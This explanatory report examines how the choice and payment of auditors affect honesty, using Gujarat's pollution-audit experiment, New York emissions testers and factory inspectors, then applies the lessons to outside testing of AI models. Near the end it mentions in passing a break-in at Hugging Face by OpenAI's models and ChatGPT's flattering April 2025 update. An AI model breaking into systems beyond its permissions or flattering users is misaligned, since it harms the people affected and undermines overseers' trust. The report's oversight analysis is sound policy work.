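- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the colleges' results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

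Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there didn't know this might happen, and it had no effect on their pay. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with a second measurement in both groups.

### How much false reporting fell

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. If plants had been aiming to comply at the lowest cost, the colleges' measurements would also have clustered just under the limit.

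| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between reported and repeated readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

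A standard deviation describes how much readings vary from plant to plant, so it can be used to combine readings for pollutants measured in different units. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and removed about 70% of the average gap. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. The same firms evidently did more honest work when the terms changed, so the improvement was not simply a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors.

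### How much pollution fell

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

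The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the drop in false reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping these readings because the same plants had records of breaking the limits, and other samples from them were also far above average.

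The share of readings within the legal limits rose only slightly, from 57% to 60%. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still exceed the limits. At plants that discharged without further treatment, one common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

These plants also had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10% of the time. It did so more than 70% of the time when the reading was above ten times the limit. Honest audits probably wouldn't have reduced pollution much if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

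Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they count only equipment in the cost of reducing pollution.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

Each plant under the new system got all four parts of the package, so the experiment measures their combined effect and can't show how much random assignment alone would have cut false reports. Testing every combination of the four parts would have required 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

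The parts probably also depend on one another. If the fund had paid a fixed fee but plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would still have won business. If auditors had been assigned at random but nobody had repeated their measurements, an auditor could have kept the fee and invented the readings, or taken a bribe. If the fee had stayed the same, even an honest auditor couldn't have afforded to do the work.

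Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 more to take real ones. On average, then, dishonest auditors would have lost money by becoming honest, unless they expected to be caught if they kept cheating.

The researchers could estimate the separate effect of only one part, the accuracy bonus, because it began a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during 2009, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. There was no such rise at the other plants. Auditors had been underreporting pollution, so the rise suggests that the bonus made them more honest.

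This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time. The researchers had also just shown the auditors how they would have scored in 2009 and allocated plants to them again. Learning that someone was really comparing the readings may have mattered as much as the bonus.

### The reform without the repeat measurements

The regulator's leaders approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which they got in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants pay the auditors a fixed fee.

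Gujarat's permanent version left out the repeat measurements. As of 2019, officials were still checking audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to measure again, according to 3ie. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and kept the rest for later. Money, staff and the influence of existing auditors may all have been obstacles. The 80% fall in false reports came from a package that Gujarat hasn't fully adopted, so the permanent version may well achieve less.

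A later check gives some reason for concern. *Other important issues*, a chapter by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India in a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, covers audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The audits' air measurements didn't match those from the regulator's inspections or continuous monitors. The chapter doesn't give the size or direction of the differences, and the units included refineries and power stations, unlike the textile plants in the experiment. The national auditor also criticized Gujarat for not publishing the audits.

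Other states showed interest but changed little. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) issued an order under which it would choose auditors at random and pay them itself. Certain plants that submitted an audit would be exempt from routine inspections. But officials told 3ie that they were still following older national rules, which as of 2019 only required plants to certify their own compliance each year. Exempting plants from routine inspections would also have left the regulator with little to compare their audits with.

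India introduced national audit rules in 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will be assigned to projects at random and cannot have financial ties to those projects. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. If those guidelines let a company pay the auditor it picked, that part of the system will closely resemble Gujarat's before the experiment.

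Someone would also have to act on the better reports, but almost half of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025.

### Emissions testers who compete for customers

In New York State, drivers choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. Many garages also do repairs, so a satisfied driver may bring in business worth far more than the test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient when they faced competition.

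Competition between garages had a larger effect on the results of cars built before 1996. Those cars took a tailpipe test that a mechanic could cheat on, even by testing a different car, while newer cars took a computerized test that was harder to manipulate. Areas with many garages might also have cleaner cars, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effect was larger for the older cars.

Fixing the price of a test therefore doesn't make testers honest if customers can still choose among them. Adding testers can increase dishonesty, because a driver who fails at one garage has more places to try.

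### Factory inspectors who return, and who pays them

Clothing brands and other large companies hire inspectors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 of these inspections in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. Inspectors reported an average of 5.9 violations when the factory or its agent paid, compared with 6.5 when the brand paid. Teams that included someone who had inspected the same factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

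These comparisons control for lasting differences between factories, but nobody assigned the payer at random. Short and colleagues also had no second measurement, so they could count the violations inspectors reported but not the ones inspectors missed. In 2012 a factory fire in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits, weeks after inspectors had certified the building's working conditions.

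Who paid the auditor made much less difference here than the new system did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand nearly always decided who would pay, so a factory that paid didn't necessarily have the power to shop around for an auditor. The data also come from a single auditing company, so they can't show how often factories moved to a more lenient one.

Inspectors with more training found more violations, and so did more experienced ones, up to a point, but inspectors who were familiar with a factory tended to find fewer there. A brand can get the benefit of experience without the familiarity by sending experienced inspectors to factories they haven't visited.

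### Who chooses and pays the people who test AI models

Nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission, so the company normally chooses its own testers. A group that is no longer invited can't easily get access another way.

That gives a company influence even over testers it doesn't pay. METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. It still needs the companies' cooperation to do its work. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant under the new system could neither choose its auditor nor turn one away.

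A tester's access depends on what the company agrees to show. A tester who can only send questions to a model will miss things that its training records or internal reasoning would reveal. Even the four groups that joined OpenAI's assessment programme in November 2026 got less access than Altman had promised.

A company may also control what its auditor publishes. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI removed anything. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a report with much worse findings.

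METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its public release. But employees may have been using a model on real work for some time before outside testers see it. Tests scheduled around launches would also miss research models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Groups that test released products have more freedom. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers used the same teenage version of ChatGPT as everyone else, so they could find that parents weren't receiving alerts. This resembles an unannounced visit by the engineering colleges, since the company can't prepare a special version for the test. But harm may already have begun by the time a released product is tested.

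### What the law requires, and what a Gujarat-style system would add

California's 2025 law on advanced AI and Europe's code of practice from the same year both let developers choose their own outside assessors. The California law requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved in a release, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Developers that sign the European code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one.

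SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, which would give those developers some protection from lawsuits. If developers can choose among several such bodies, the problem seen with New York's garages could recur. A certifier that fails a major developer could lose one of its few customers, and competing certifiers would notice the loss.

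A system modelled on Gujarat's would charge developers a levy, and a public body would assign testers at random from a qualified list. The fee would cover the full cost of the testing. A second team would repeat part of the testing, and the regulator, not the developer, would receive the full report.

Random rechecks would need to change for AI because there are so few advanced models. Suppose a tester assesses five models a year and goes easy on one of them. If a second team repeats a random 20% of the assessments, it will miss the lenient one four times in five. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified readings at many plants was much more likely to be caught. With so few models, it would make sense to repeat the most important tests on every flagship model.

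A second opinion is also harder to interpret in AI testing than it was in Gujarat, where auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods. Two honest AI teams can get different results because one had better software or more time, so the second team should rerun some of the first team's exact tests before trying its own.

These changes would do little if a bad result had no consequences. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, while the AI companies' own policies give outsiders no vote on a launch. A law could require a passing result before release, or at least require the company to explain publicly why it was going ahead without one.

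### Expertise, secrecy, delay and what outsiders miss

Few people can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of them have worked at an AI company or would like to. Assigning testers by lottery wouldn't make them independent if they all hope for a job at the same company. Requiring testers to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed would help, but it would also discourage some good candidates. Better pay may ease the shortage. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, partly because the fee covered the cost of the work. But Gujarat already had a pool of trained auditors, which regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh lacked. It would therefore be wise to start a new AI audit system with a handful of the most capable models.

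Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since a full report on a dangerous model could help a competitor copy it or a criminal misuse it. Testers can work inside the company's systems and give the complete report only to the regulator, which would decide what to remove from the public version. A public version still matters because without it people would also have to trust the regulator, as they apparently will with the audits under Meta's settlement.

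Delay is a more serious problem than it was for factories, which kept running while auditors worked. A four-week assessment would take up about half the time between OpenAI's releases. Testers could begin with an earlier version while training continued, then repeat the main tests on the final one. They would need to repeat them because late changes can interact, as they did in ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

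Outsiders can also miss what people inside the company already know. Before that update, OpenAI staff had a Slack channel about the model's flattery, which a tester with access only to the model would not have seen. Testers therefore need to interview staff and read internal discussions, and staff need to know that they can speak freely. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of METR's technical contact may make other staff more cautious.

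Assigning AI testers by lottery, as in Gujarat, doesn't require a new tester for every model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works, as in financial auditing. An AI tester could stay with one company for two or three years, long enough to understand its systems and know whom to ask. The tester would then move on before the familiarity that Short and colleagues found among factory inspectors became a problem. The company would have no say in choosing the next tester.
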